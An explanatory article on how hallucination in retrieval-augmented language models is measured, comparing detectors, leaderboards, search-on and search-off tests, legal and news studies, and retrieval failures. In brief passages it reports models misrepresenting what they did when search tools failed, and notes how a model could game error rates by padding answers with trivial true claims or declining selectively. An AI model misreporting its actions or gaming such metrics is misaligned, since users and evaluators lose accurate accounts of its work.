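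Developers train hallucination detectors on labelled examples. One such detector is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), made by Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. HHEM compares a summary with its source and gives it a score between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. The open version has 110 million weights, which is small for a language model, so it takes little compute to run. Vectara also uses HHEM for a public leaderboard. It asks each model to summarise the same articles using only the information in them, and the model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that HHEM flags.

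*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives the median length of the original articles as about 217 words. By April 2025, Vectara listed hallucination rates below 1% for the best models on these articles, including 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. Late that year the company moved to more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are technically complex, such as an extract from an electronics manual. On the new set, the lowest rate rose to 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all had rates above 10%.

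### How often detectors are wrong

Vectara has a commercial interest in its detector, but its researchers have published some of the least flattering evidence about it. Tamber and colleagues, most of whom work or worked there, compared detectors' verdicts with human labels on four datasets. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad summaries a detector catches and the share of good ones it passes. A detector that gives every summary the same verdict scores 50%.

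| Detector, judging whole summaries | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, a larger trained detector | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as an LLM judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |

AggreFact contains summaries by systems older than ChatGPT, and TofuEval contains summaries of meetings. Vectara's HHEM scored only 64.4% on RAGTruth, even though Vectara had trained it on RAGTruth's training set. This score is for the open version of HHEM, while the newer leaderboard uses a commercial version.

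The low scores for HHEM and GPT-4o in the FaithBench column are partly a result of how the articles were selected. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 660 summaries by ten models, choosing articles on which popular detectors, including these two, often disagreed. No detector scored above 58% in the original study. These scores fairly measure how detectors handle difficult cases, but not how often they err on ordinary ones.

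People also struggle with the difficult cases. Most of the eleven annotators were specialists in hallucination detection, yet when they worked independently their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, their agreement on telling clearly good summaries from clearly bad ones was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.58 when they also had to pick out doubtful cases.

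Bao and colleagues gave hallucinations three labels. Unwanted hallucinations are clear and harmful, benign ones add something absent from the article but supported by common knowledge or logic, and questionable ones are open to dispute. Which labels are counted affects how the models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, with 49% of its summaries affected. When all three kinds counted, its rate rose to 84% and it tied for seventh, because it often added benign background.

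Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge, which uses an LLM and human-labeled examples to judge summaries. For each new summary, the LLM receives other models' summaries of the same article, along with the spans people marked in them and their reasons. These examples show what mistakes about that article look like. On a version of FaithBench with 750 summaries, FaithJudge scored 84.0% using o3-mini, while the best detector without such examples scored 68.8%.

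FaithJudge can compare models on a fixed set of articles, but it needs labeled summaries of every article. A law firm that wants to check answers about its own contracts won't have labeled summaries of them.

A judge that scores 84% can still greatly distort measured hallucination rates. In that test, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 bad summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones. At those rates, a model that hallucinates in 5% of its summaries would appear to do so in about 17%, because most of the flags would be false alarms. A model with a true rate of 20% would appear at 27%, so a fourfold difference would look much smaller. The test used difficult cases, so false alarms should be rarer on ordinary text.

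A detector that misses most hallucinations makes models look more accurate than they are. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a Vectara detector that raised no false alarms but caught only 26.9% of the hallucinated answers. At that detection rate, a model that hallucinates in 10% of its answers would appear to do so in only 2.7%. The page doesn't give the detector's version, so this is weak evidence about the current leaderboard.

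*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found a severe lack of long-context RAG tests for detectors, partly because longer texts are harder for people to label. *FaithBench*'s passages are mostly a few hundred words long. Vectara reports higher hallucination rates on longer articles. Models probably do make more mistakes on them, but HHEM may too, and the leaderboard alone can't show how much of the increase comes from each.

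### Removing the context

Another kind of detector computes its score without labeled examples, by measuring how much less probable a sentence becomes when the retrieved passage is removed. The probability should drop if the sentence is based on the passage, and change little if the model made the sentence up from its parametric knowledge.

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested this idea on individual sentences. A scoring model, which need not be the one that wrote the answer, reads the finished answer twice, once with the retrieved context and once without. The score for a sentence is the average change in the log-probability of its tokens:

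$$\text{gap}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, c) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})\right]$$

Here y is the sentence, n is its length in tokens, y_t is the t-th token, y_{1:t-1} is the text before it, and c is the retrieved context. The detector flags sentences with a small gap.

Suppose a leaflet gives a lighthouse's opening date as 1817 but doesn't mention its lamp. In this example, the numbers are invented and each answer is treated as one token. The scoring model might give "1817" a probability of 0.9 with the leaflet and 0.01 without it, a gap of 4.5 in natural logarithms. For "electricity", as the answer to what powers the lamp, the probabilities might be 0.6 with the leaflet and 0.5 without it, a gap of only about 0.2. The detector therefore correctly flags the sentence about the lamp as unsupported.

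Bouke measured how well such scores rank sentences using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported sentence is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On RAGTruth, the gap reached 0.745 with the largest scoring model, compared with 0.831 for a version of MiniCheck that read the full context and 0.853 for an LLM judge. But with a small scoring model, the gap still reached 0.717 using about a forty-seventh of the LLM judge's computation.

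The method works worst when the scoring model can predict the answer without the passage. For example, an answer that repeats the year of the first Moon landing from a passage is fully supported, but 1969 is probable with or without the passage, so the gap is small. On RAGBench, a set of short questions like this, the AUC fell to 0.603. The method can also miss an invented sentence that fits the topic of the passage, because removing the passage makes the whole topic less probable. Bouke's recommendation to use the detector for choosing which sentences a person should check seems about right.

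*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same dependence inside the model by tracing each part of an answer back through the network to the earlier text that contributed to it. Hallucinated parts tend to depend more on what the model has just written and less on the supplied context. The method needs access to the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

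### Why rankings disagree

A model can recall facts well and still stray from a document it is given. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, its closed-book test of factual recall, Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13, ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On Vectara's newer summary test, HHEM flagged 13.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries. The model ranked outside the top 25, while the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked first.

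The two results are compatible. Gemini 3 Pro's lead on AA-Omniscience came mainly from the number of questions it got right, and outside knowledge earns no credit in a summarization test. It may even hurt, if the model adds a true detail that the article leaves out. The 4% rate that Artificial Analysis measured for Gemini 4 Argon is likewise a poor guide to how closely the model will follow a contract or a medical record, because it measures how often the model guesses when it can't recall a fact.

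Tests of the same ability can disagree too. Bao and colleagues note that Galileo's Hallucination Index, another leaderboard for answers based on supplied text, ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best proprietary model, but it came fourth or lower on *FaithBench*. o3-mini's hallucination rate is 0.8% on Vectara's original leaderboard and 12.5% in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). The two tests used different articles and different judges, so it is unclear how much of the fifteenfold difference comes from each change.

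### Length, abstention and sampling

A hallucination rate also depends on whether it counts claims, sentences or whole answers. Bouke's RAGTruth sample contained 600 responses, half of them chosen because they included a hallucination. Of the 4,191 sentences in those responses, 534 were unsupported, so the sample's hallucination rate was 50% by response and 13% by sentence.

When a single error fails the whole answer, longer answers are more likely to fail. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 18% in an answer with 10 claims and 64% in one with 50. Models that reason for longer often write longer answers. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources with reasoning off and 920 at the highest reasoning setting, which gave it more chances to get a citation wrong.

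When fabrication is measured as the share of claims that are false, a model can lower its rate by adding true claims. An answer with 2 false claims out of 10 has a rate of 20%. If the model adds 10 obvious truths, the rate drops to 10%, but the reader still gets the same two false claims. A model stuck in a loop could also lower its rate by repeating one true sentence, which is one reason to measure repetition separately.

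A model can also score well by making a few safe claims and stopping, so some tests measure recall too, which is the share of the facts needed for a good answer that the model gives. Fan and colleagues instead judge five randomly chosen claims from each response, and argue that this keeps models comparable. Sampling stops long responses from dominating the average. But a response with five safe claims will still score higher than a more useful one in which a tenth of the claims are wrong, so sampling doesn't replace a measure of recall.

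Sampling also makes single responses hard to assess. If one of a response's 20 claims is fabricated, a sample of five will miss it three times out of four. HalluHard judges up to 1,500 claims in each field, which is plenty for estimating an average. However, these claims are less informative than 1,500 unrelated ones, because a model sometimes repeats the same wrong citation later in a conversation.

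Declining to answer lowers the rate on all these tests. A model that would make mistakes in its summaries of 10 articles out of 100 has a rate of 10% if it summarises them all, but zero if it declines those 10, because Vectara leaves refusals out of the calculation. The company therefore also publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and restricted its list of the top 25 to models that summarised at least 95%. HalluHard's extractor also skips expressions of uncertainty, so a model that writes "I would need to check the judgment" makes no claim that can be marked wrong. Declining is often right, but testing whether a model declines at the right time requires questions whose answers are missing from the documents.

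HalluHard can also miss fabrications because its extractor takes only claims tied to a source, so an invented detail with no citation isn't counted. Under the instructions for legal questions, the judge records no hallucination if it can't open a cited page. A fabricated quotation from a paywalled court ruling could therefore pass.

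## How much retrieval reduces fabrication

The first evidence came from human ratings. Lewis and colleagues (2020) gave two systems an answer, such as "The World Cup", and had each write a clue for it in the style of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* One system, RAG, used retrieval, and the other, BART, was the same kind of generator without it. Across 452 pairs of clues, raters found the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the BART clue more factual in 7.1%. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster et al., 2021) tested chatbots that looked up Wikipedia passages before replying. Human raters judged that these chatbots made up facts much less often than similar models without retrieval. But the models in both studies were very small by today's standards and stored little factual knowledge, so retrieval had a lot to add. Current models can recall far more, so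 retrieval has less to add on familiar subjects.

The best way to measure the effect is to give one model the same questions twice, once with search and once without. Few published tests do this. Most studies of commercial products measure only the version with search, so they show how many errors remain with search, but not how many there would be without it.

### HalluHard with search on and off

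Fan and colleagues ran the HalluHard test with and without search on two models from late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking (a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before it answers). Both companies have since released stronger models. The researchers tested Google's Gemini models only without search, because the judge couldn't open the links that Gemini's search returned. The open-weight models had no built-in search.

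The test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions came from an earlier study of legal research tools. One is whether a witness may testify that, the night before an alleged assault, the defendant spoke of leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The research questions start from papers published by 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. The medical questions draw on published guidelines and resemble written exam questions. The programming questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir, and include a request for five Scala libraries for a particular networking job.

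To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the three-turn conversations in each of the first three fields and all 200 in programming, so the rates below come from 500 conversations per model. The programming rates are shares of 600 whole responses, and the rates in the other fields are shares of claims.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
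|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

On average, search halved the hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. For GPT-5.2-thinking, search reduced hallucination more than the upgrade from GPT-5-thinking, which OpenAI released four months earlier. GPT-5-thinking averaged 64.8% without search. The newer model's rate was 11 points lower without search, and adding search lowered it by nearly 16 more.

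The hallucination rates without search are high partly because, outside programming, the model has to cite its sources from memory. Suppose a model correctly recalls that a lighthouse opened in 1817 but attributes the date to the wrong county history. The claim is true, but HalluHard counts it as a hallucination because the cited source doesn't support it. Some of the improvement from search therefore comes from better citations, and the test can't show how much comes from better factual accuracy.

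In another respect, HalluHard may understate what search can do. Its research and medical questions come from documents old enough that the models could have seen them in training. Search should make a bigger difference for questions about events after training, such as a court ruling from last week, because a model without search has no information about them.

### Two results in the wrong direction

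GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal questions with search, at 35.6% against 33.5% without it. The difference is probably noise, since it is smaller than the variation Fan and colleagues found when they ran another model, GLM-4.7, at three temperature settings. Its rates on legal questions were 67.7%, 64.6% and 69.4%, with no consistent direction. The GPT-5.2-thinking result is still surprising, because a benefit as large as the one in research or medicine would have shown up clearly.

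One possible reason is that many of the legal questions depend on established rules. The question about the mother 1,000 miles away concerns hearsay, which evidence textbooks cover, so a model may already know the rule and mainly need to apply it. More reasoning helped GPT-5.2, though unevenly. Its legal rate without search was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at the highest. At that highest setting, the model without search did better than the model with search at its default setting. But Opus 4.5 gained nothing from extra reasoning and improved by almost 12 points with search. Both models faced the same kinds of question, so established rules can't be the whole explanation.

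The second reversal was in programming, where the rate for Opus 4.5 rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. With 600 responses in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Most of the rise came from Elixir, the least familiar of the four languages to most programmers, where the rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%. In R it stayed at 30.0%. GPT-5.2-thinking improved in all four languages, and in Python its rate fell from 30.0% to 11.3%.

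Search can clearly help with programming, since the documentation that lists a library's real functions is usually online. It is unclear why search helped only one of the two models. Claude decides when to search, so it may have written much of its code without looking anything up, and switching search on would then change little. This is only a guess, because the published rates don't include the number of searches each model made.

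### Real sources that do not support the claim

Fan and colleagues also report reference and content failures separately for the research questions. With search, Opus 4.5's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2-thinking's reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and its content failures from 73.8% to 51.6%.

The content figures include most of the reference failures, so the two problems can be separated by subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate. The remainder is the share of claims that cite a real, correctly described source for something it doesn't contain.

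| Research questions | Wrong or invented source | Real source, unsupported content | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

With or without search, almost half of all GPT-5.2-thinking's claims cited a real source that didn't support them (middle column). Search did make the model somewhat better at describing sources. Many more of its claims cited a real source, and among claims with a correct reference, the share with unsupported content fell from 66% to 49%. But a user who checked only whether each cited paper existed would find few problems and could easily conclude that the answers were sound.

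Opus 4.5 improved much more. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited encyclopedic sources far more often than GPT did, while GPT more often retrieved research papers, and they think this difference probably explains the gap. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so GPT may often have described papers it couldn't read. An encyclopedia article is an ordinary web page, and a broad statement about a topic is easier to support than a detail from a paper's methods section.

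If that is right, Opus 4.5's lower rate doesn't necessarily make it the better research assistant, because HalluHard measures whether claims have support, not how useful they are. Encyclopedia articles may serve a student who wants an introduction to survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, but they don't help a statistician who wants to know how one particular paper handled missing observations.

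Other evidence suggests that references are especially unreliable without search. In Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, a repost of a news article, the AI researcher Akari Asai describes testing GPT-5 on scientific literature without internet access. GPT-5 fabricated or muddled 39% of its citations, half as many as the older GPT-4o. This is close to Opus 4.5's 38.6% without search in HalluHard, though the tests differ too much for the match to mean much. With search, the share of bad references in HalluHard was around 7%.

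### Errors in later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose during conversations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the context. To check, they looked at models without search on the research questions and counted how many wrong references from the first turn appeared again later. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%), GPT-5.2-thinking repeated 19 of 152 (12.5%), and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%).

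These counts show that models reuse their own wrong references, but this reuse probably doesn't explain most of the rise, since at least four in five wrong references never came back. The follow-up questions may also be harder, because the language model that plays the user is told to be specific and so tends to ask for details that fewer sources cover.

In programming, by contrast, rates fell in later turns. Those conversations usually opened with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which left the model fewer chances to invent a library. Both patterns fit the idea that the difficulty of the question matters at least as much as the length of the conversation.

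A fresh search in each turn might correct an earlier mistake, but the mistake would remain in the context alongside the new results. The published counts of repeated references don't cover models with search.

### Short questions and biographies

Search makes a much bigger difference to short factual questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5-thinking without web access answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. With web search it can reach 95.1% correct, according to Fan and colleagues, who cite the figure to argue that the test has become too easy. At most 4.9% of its answers can be wrong at that level, about an eighth of the share without search. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are mistaken, so a model with search has very little room to improve on this test.

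OpenAI also compared models' longer answers with browsing on and off. The prompts came from FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people, and from the two halves of LongFact, one about broad concepts and the other about particular people, places and things. One copy of OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each response and grouped them into batches of ten. Another copy, with a browser, marked each claim true, false or unsure. OpenAI charted the shares of wrong claims in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

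| Prompts | GPT-5-thinking, browsing off | GPT-5-thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact people, places and things | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing removed about three quarters of the errors in biographies for both models, but only between a quarter and a little under half of the errors on LongFact. Biographies are full of dates, job titles and places of birth, which are the arbitrary facts that a model is most likely to get wrong from memory, and which are easy to look up. Explanations of broad concepts contain fewer such facts, and the models already made few mistakes in them.

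The difference between models can be larger than the effect of browsing. GPT-5-thinking with browsing off made fewer errors on all three sets than o3 with browsing on. So a developer choosing between an older model with search and a newer one without it can't assume that the older model will be more accurate.

These are a company's tests of its own models, graded by one of the models under test. Comparing the two versions of each model is still useful, because the same grader scored both. Grading errors could explain a difference as small as 1.1% against 0.7%, but not the drop from 24.2% to 5.7%.

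### Browsing in everyday use

In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, OpenAI tested its models with browsing on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and had another model with web access look for factual errors. GPT-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. The newer model averaged 7.2 correct claims per response against o3's 7.7, so its lower error rates didn't come from saying much less.

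The 4.5% rate is several times GPT-5-thinking's rate of roughly 1% on LongFact and FActScore with browsing, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because the everyday test used a different grading procedure. Human reviewers agreed with that test's grader on 75% of claims, and when OpenAI examined the disagreements, the grader had tended to catch real errors that the reviewers missed. The exact rate is therefore still fairly uncertain. OpenAI ran this test only with browsing on, so it doesn't measure how much browsing helped.

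To test what happens when search tools fail, OpenAI disabled them or made them return error codes, then counted the responses that misrepresented what the model had done or found. The rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5-thinking, which OpenAI had trained to admit when it couldn't complete a task. So a product that performs well while its search works may fabricate often during an outage, and an average over mostly normal days would barely show it.

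### Scores from different questions

FACTS, a set of factuality tests that Google published in late 2025, includes a closed-book test and a search test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led at launch, answering 76.4% of questions correctly in the closed-book test and 83.8% in the search test. The gap of about seven points doesn't measure the benefit of search, because the two tests use different questions. The closed-book questions are trivia with answers in Wikipedia, while the search questions often require a model to find several facts in sequence. If the search questions are harder, as seems likely, the gap understates the benefit. Google would have to run the same questions with and without search to measure by how much.

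Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* advises caution because Google designed the tests on which its own model came first. Google kept part of the question set private so that developers couldn't train on it, gave the models an outside search engine, Brave, and opened the leaderboard to other companies' models. These precautions make the ranking more believable, but the two scores still aren't a test of retrieval.

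### Legal research tools

Law firms were early customers of RAG because an invented court case can get a lawyer into serious trouble. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve from the companies' own legal databases. They asked each tool about 200 legal questions and checked the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33% across the tools, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval.

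The comparison with GPT-4 suggests that retrieval helped, but the tools also differed from GPT-4 in their instructions and possibly in their underlying models, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to retrieval. The products also date from 2024, and their makers have had two years to improve them. The study's most durable finding is that LexisNexis's advertised promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations covered reference failures but not content failures, since a linked citation can lead to a real case that doesn't say what the tool reports.

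HalluHard reuses many of the questions from this study, but its 33.0% for Opus 4.5 with search isn't comparable to the 33% for the worst legal tool. HalluHard's rate is a share of claims, while Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers. Counted by answer, Opus 4.5's rate would probably be above a third, although it also faced follow-up questions and a strict citation rule that the legal tools did not.

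### Answers about the news

News is a natural use for search because a model's training stops before today's events. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, appeared in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

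Besides fabrications, the 45% includes answers that left out important context or blurred the line between fact and opinion, which the journalists judged by their own newsrooms' standards. The 20% is closer to what HalluHard or OpenAI would count, though it still mixes invented claims with outdated ones. For example, an assistant that names a minister who resigned last month may have copied the name correctly from an old article.

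The study didn't test models without search, and it hardly could have, because a closed-book model asked about this morning's news can only decline or guess. Since search clearly makes such answers possible, it would be more useful to compare them with what people would otherwise have read, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

### Why the gain depends on the question

Search removed most wrong answers on SimpleQA and most errors in biographies, but only about a third of GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucinations on research and medical questions. Several differences between these tasks probably contribute to this gap.

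Whether retrieval finds an answer depends partly on how many pages contain it. The year of a famous battle appears on thousands of pages, and a model needs only one of them. A detail from an obscure paper may appear only in that paper. Suppose each relevant page has an independent 30% chance of turning up in the search results. The chance of finding at least one is 97% if ten pages contain the answer, but 30% if only one does.

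How much retrieval helps also depends on where on the page the answer is. Fan and colleagues point out that paper titles and function names are repeated all over the web, whereas a paper's detailed findings and a function's exact behavior usually appear only in the full text. A search result that gives the title, authors and abstract is enough to fix a reference but not to describe the paper's third experiment, and a model that has only the abstract can still write a fluent paragraph about that experiment.

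The scoring also differs. On SimpleQA, a model has to give one short answer, which it can base on any evidence. A cited answer must also match its source, so a true statement with the wrong link fails.

The size of the gain also depends on how accurately the model answers without retrieval. On LongFact, GPT-5-thinking got only about 1% of claims wrong without browsing, so search could lower its error rate by at most about one percentage point. Search could help far more on SimpleQA, whose short questions were chosen to be hard to answer from memory. Retrieval helps most when the model can't answer from memory and a web page states the answer plainly. For niche, detailed questions, there is often no such page.

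Fan and colleagues are fairly hopeful that detailed answers with citations will improve as models spend more computation and read the full documents. They consider niche facts intrinsically harder, because new ones keep appearing. That ordering seems doubtful for a model that can search. A new fact with its own web page, such as the date a small museum reopened, is easy to retrieve even if few people know it. The details of a long technical document are harder, because the model still has much to do after finding the document.

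## When the right evidence is not retrieved

A model with search can answer wrongly because the search missed the evidence, or because the model misused evidence that the search found. A simple formula separates the two:

$$\text{total error} = r\,e_1 + (1-r)\,e_2$$

Here r is the share of questions for which the system retrieves enough evidence, e₁ is the error rate on those questions, and e₂ is the error rate on the rest.

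Suppose, with invented numbers, that a museum's assistant retrieves enough evidence for 90% of questions. It answers 5% of those wrong and 40% of the others wrong, so its total error rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 8.5%. Failed searches affect a tenth of the questions but account for nearly half of the errors. Retrieving enough evidence for 95% of questions would lower the total to 6.75%. Halving the error rate on questions with enough evidence would instead lower it to 6.25%. Halving the error rate on the other questions alone, perhaps by getting the assistant to decline more often, would lower it to 6.5%.

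Changing the search can alter more than one of these numbers. A better search might raise r to 0.95 but return more misleading passages for the questions it still fails on. If that raised e₂ to 75%, the total error would be back at 8.5%.

### What counts as enough evidence

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. A relevant passage can still be insufficient. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a 404 error can come from a mistyped address is insufficient, but one that identifies the laboratory as CERN is sufficient.

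The CERN story is widely regarded as a myth, but the second passage still meets the definition, which doesn't require the answer to be true. This makes the definition usable in a working system, which doesn't have the right answers to compare with. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge 115 question-context pairs, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of them. When they applied the method to standard test sets, they found that 55.4% of the questions in MuSiQue, which require combining two to four facts, came with insufficient context.

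The documents being searched may not contain the answer, or the search may miss it because of how the user worded the question. The search may also return passages that cover the right subject but lack the needed fact, are out of date, or contradict each other.

### When the wording defeats the search

Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, tested how much the wording of a question matters. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite questions from four public datasets to be less formal, harder to read or more polite, using 5,000 questions per dataset for each change. One plain question became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" They also added typos to questions, or translated them into Afrikaans and back. They ran all of these versions through two embedding retrievers and gave the top five passages to nine open-weight models.

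Retrieval scores, which measured how well the top five passages covered the answer, fell by an average of about 15%. All drops given here are relative to the original score. Contriever, the older retriever, had the largest drop, 40%, on informal versions of Bing searches, where its score fell from 0.25 to about 0.15. The newer ModernBERT's score fell by only 16% on these searches. Across all the datasets, politeness lowered scores by an average of 6%, typos by 19% and round-trip translation by 20%.

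Some of the translation loss probably comes from questions that changed meaning. In one example, the ship HMS Blankney became HMS Blankey, which would mislead a person too. But when annotators checked 250 rewritten questions, about 95% still had the same answer, so changes in meaning can't explain most of the losses.

Systems with retrieval were also more sensitive to wording than models alone. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, careless wording lowered answer scores by 22.5% with retrieval and 10.8% without it. Retrieval could still produce better answers overall, but its advantage was smaller.

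The right passage was often still in the results but ranked lower. With typos, Contriever's loss was 22% when Cao and colleagues counted the top five passages, but 12% when they counted the top 100. Reranking, which re-sorts the initial results with a more careful method, can move such passages back up. In a test on PopQA, reranking improved retrieval by 17% for reworded questions and 7% for the originals. Answers improved less, by 8.5% and 1.8%.

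A less reliable remedy is to have a model write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then search for real passages that resemble it. This raised retrieval scores by 2.6% on average for four of the five kinds of rewording, but lowered them by 11% for round-trip translations and by 5% for the original questions. A system that rewrites every query may therefore retrieve worse passages for users whose questions were already clear.

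### When the answer is not in the documents

Rewording a query cannot help if no document in the collection contains the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues tested how three commercial RAG systems handle this situation. In August 2026 they gave each system the same 1,000 web documents, one for each question in a checked version of SimpleQA. They then found that no document in the collection answered 18 of the questions, and kept those questions as a test of abstention. They asked each system every one of the 18 questions three times, for a total of 54 trials per system.

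A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer −4 and declining to answer 0. The 4-point penalty comes from Kalai and colleagues' formula, with a confidence threshold of 80%. On questions whose answers were absent from the documents, even a true answer scored −4 because it was unsupported.

| System | Answered correctly, all questions | Declined, all questions | Answered anyway when the answer was absent | Penalty-aware score |
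|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

Gemini had the highest accuracy and answered 53 of the 54 trials where the answer was absent. It got 33 right, presumably from parametric knowledge, and 20 wrong. Its error rate was 37% on these trials and about 2.4% on the other questions. Because few trials lacked the answer, its total error rate was only 3%.

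If a fifth of the answers were missing from the collection and Gemini's two error rates stayed the same, the error formula would put its total error at about 9%. With private documents, which parametric knowledge rarely covers, the system might still answer 98% of the time when the evidence was missing, and always be wrong. Its total error would then be about 22%, although Do Rosario and colleagues didn't test private documents.

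Eighteen questions are enough to tell Gemini apart from the other two systems, but not to tell those two apart. The researchers' own product, CustomGPT.ai, came last on the penalty-aware score. It was also the only system that, by mistake, did not receive an instruction to decline when it lacked an answer.

When the documents did contain the answer, 89% of CustomGPT.ai's refusals came after its search returned no citations. Gemini's search attached passages to effectively every request, and the model nearly always answered. Declining when the search returns nothing relevant can clearly work, but CustomGPT.ai declined 11% of all questions although only 1.8% lacked an answer in the documents, so most of its refusals were unnecessary.

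### When the passages are on topic but insufficient

A retrieved page that is on the right subject but lacks the answer may encourage a model to guess. It is also harder for software to handle than an empty search result, which is easy to detect. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a small open-weight model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The questions with insufficient context may have been harder, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

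Larger models also declined to answer less often when they had retrieved passages. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Part of this drop is welcome, since many of the passages contained the answer. But all the models they tested often answered wrongly when the passages lacked the information needed to answer.

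The models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Sometimes they already had the missing fact in their parametric knowledge. In other cases they could guess between two options, or use a passage to fill one gap in a longer chain of facts. A system that declined every such question would therefore lose many right answers.

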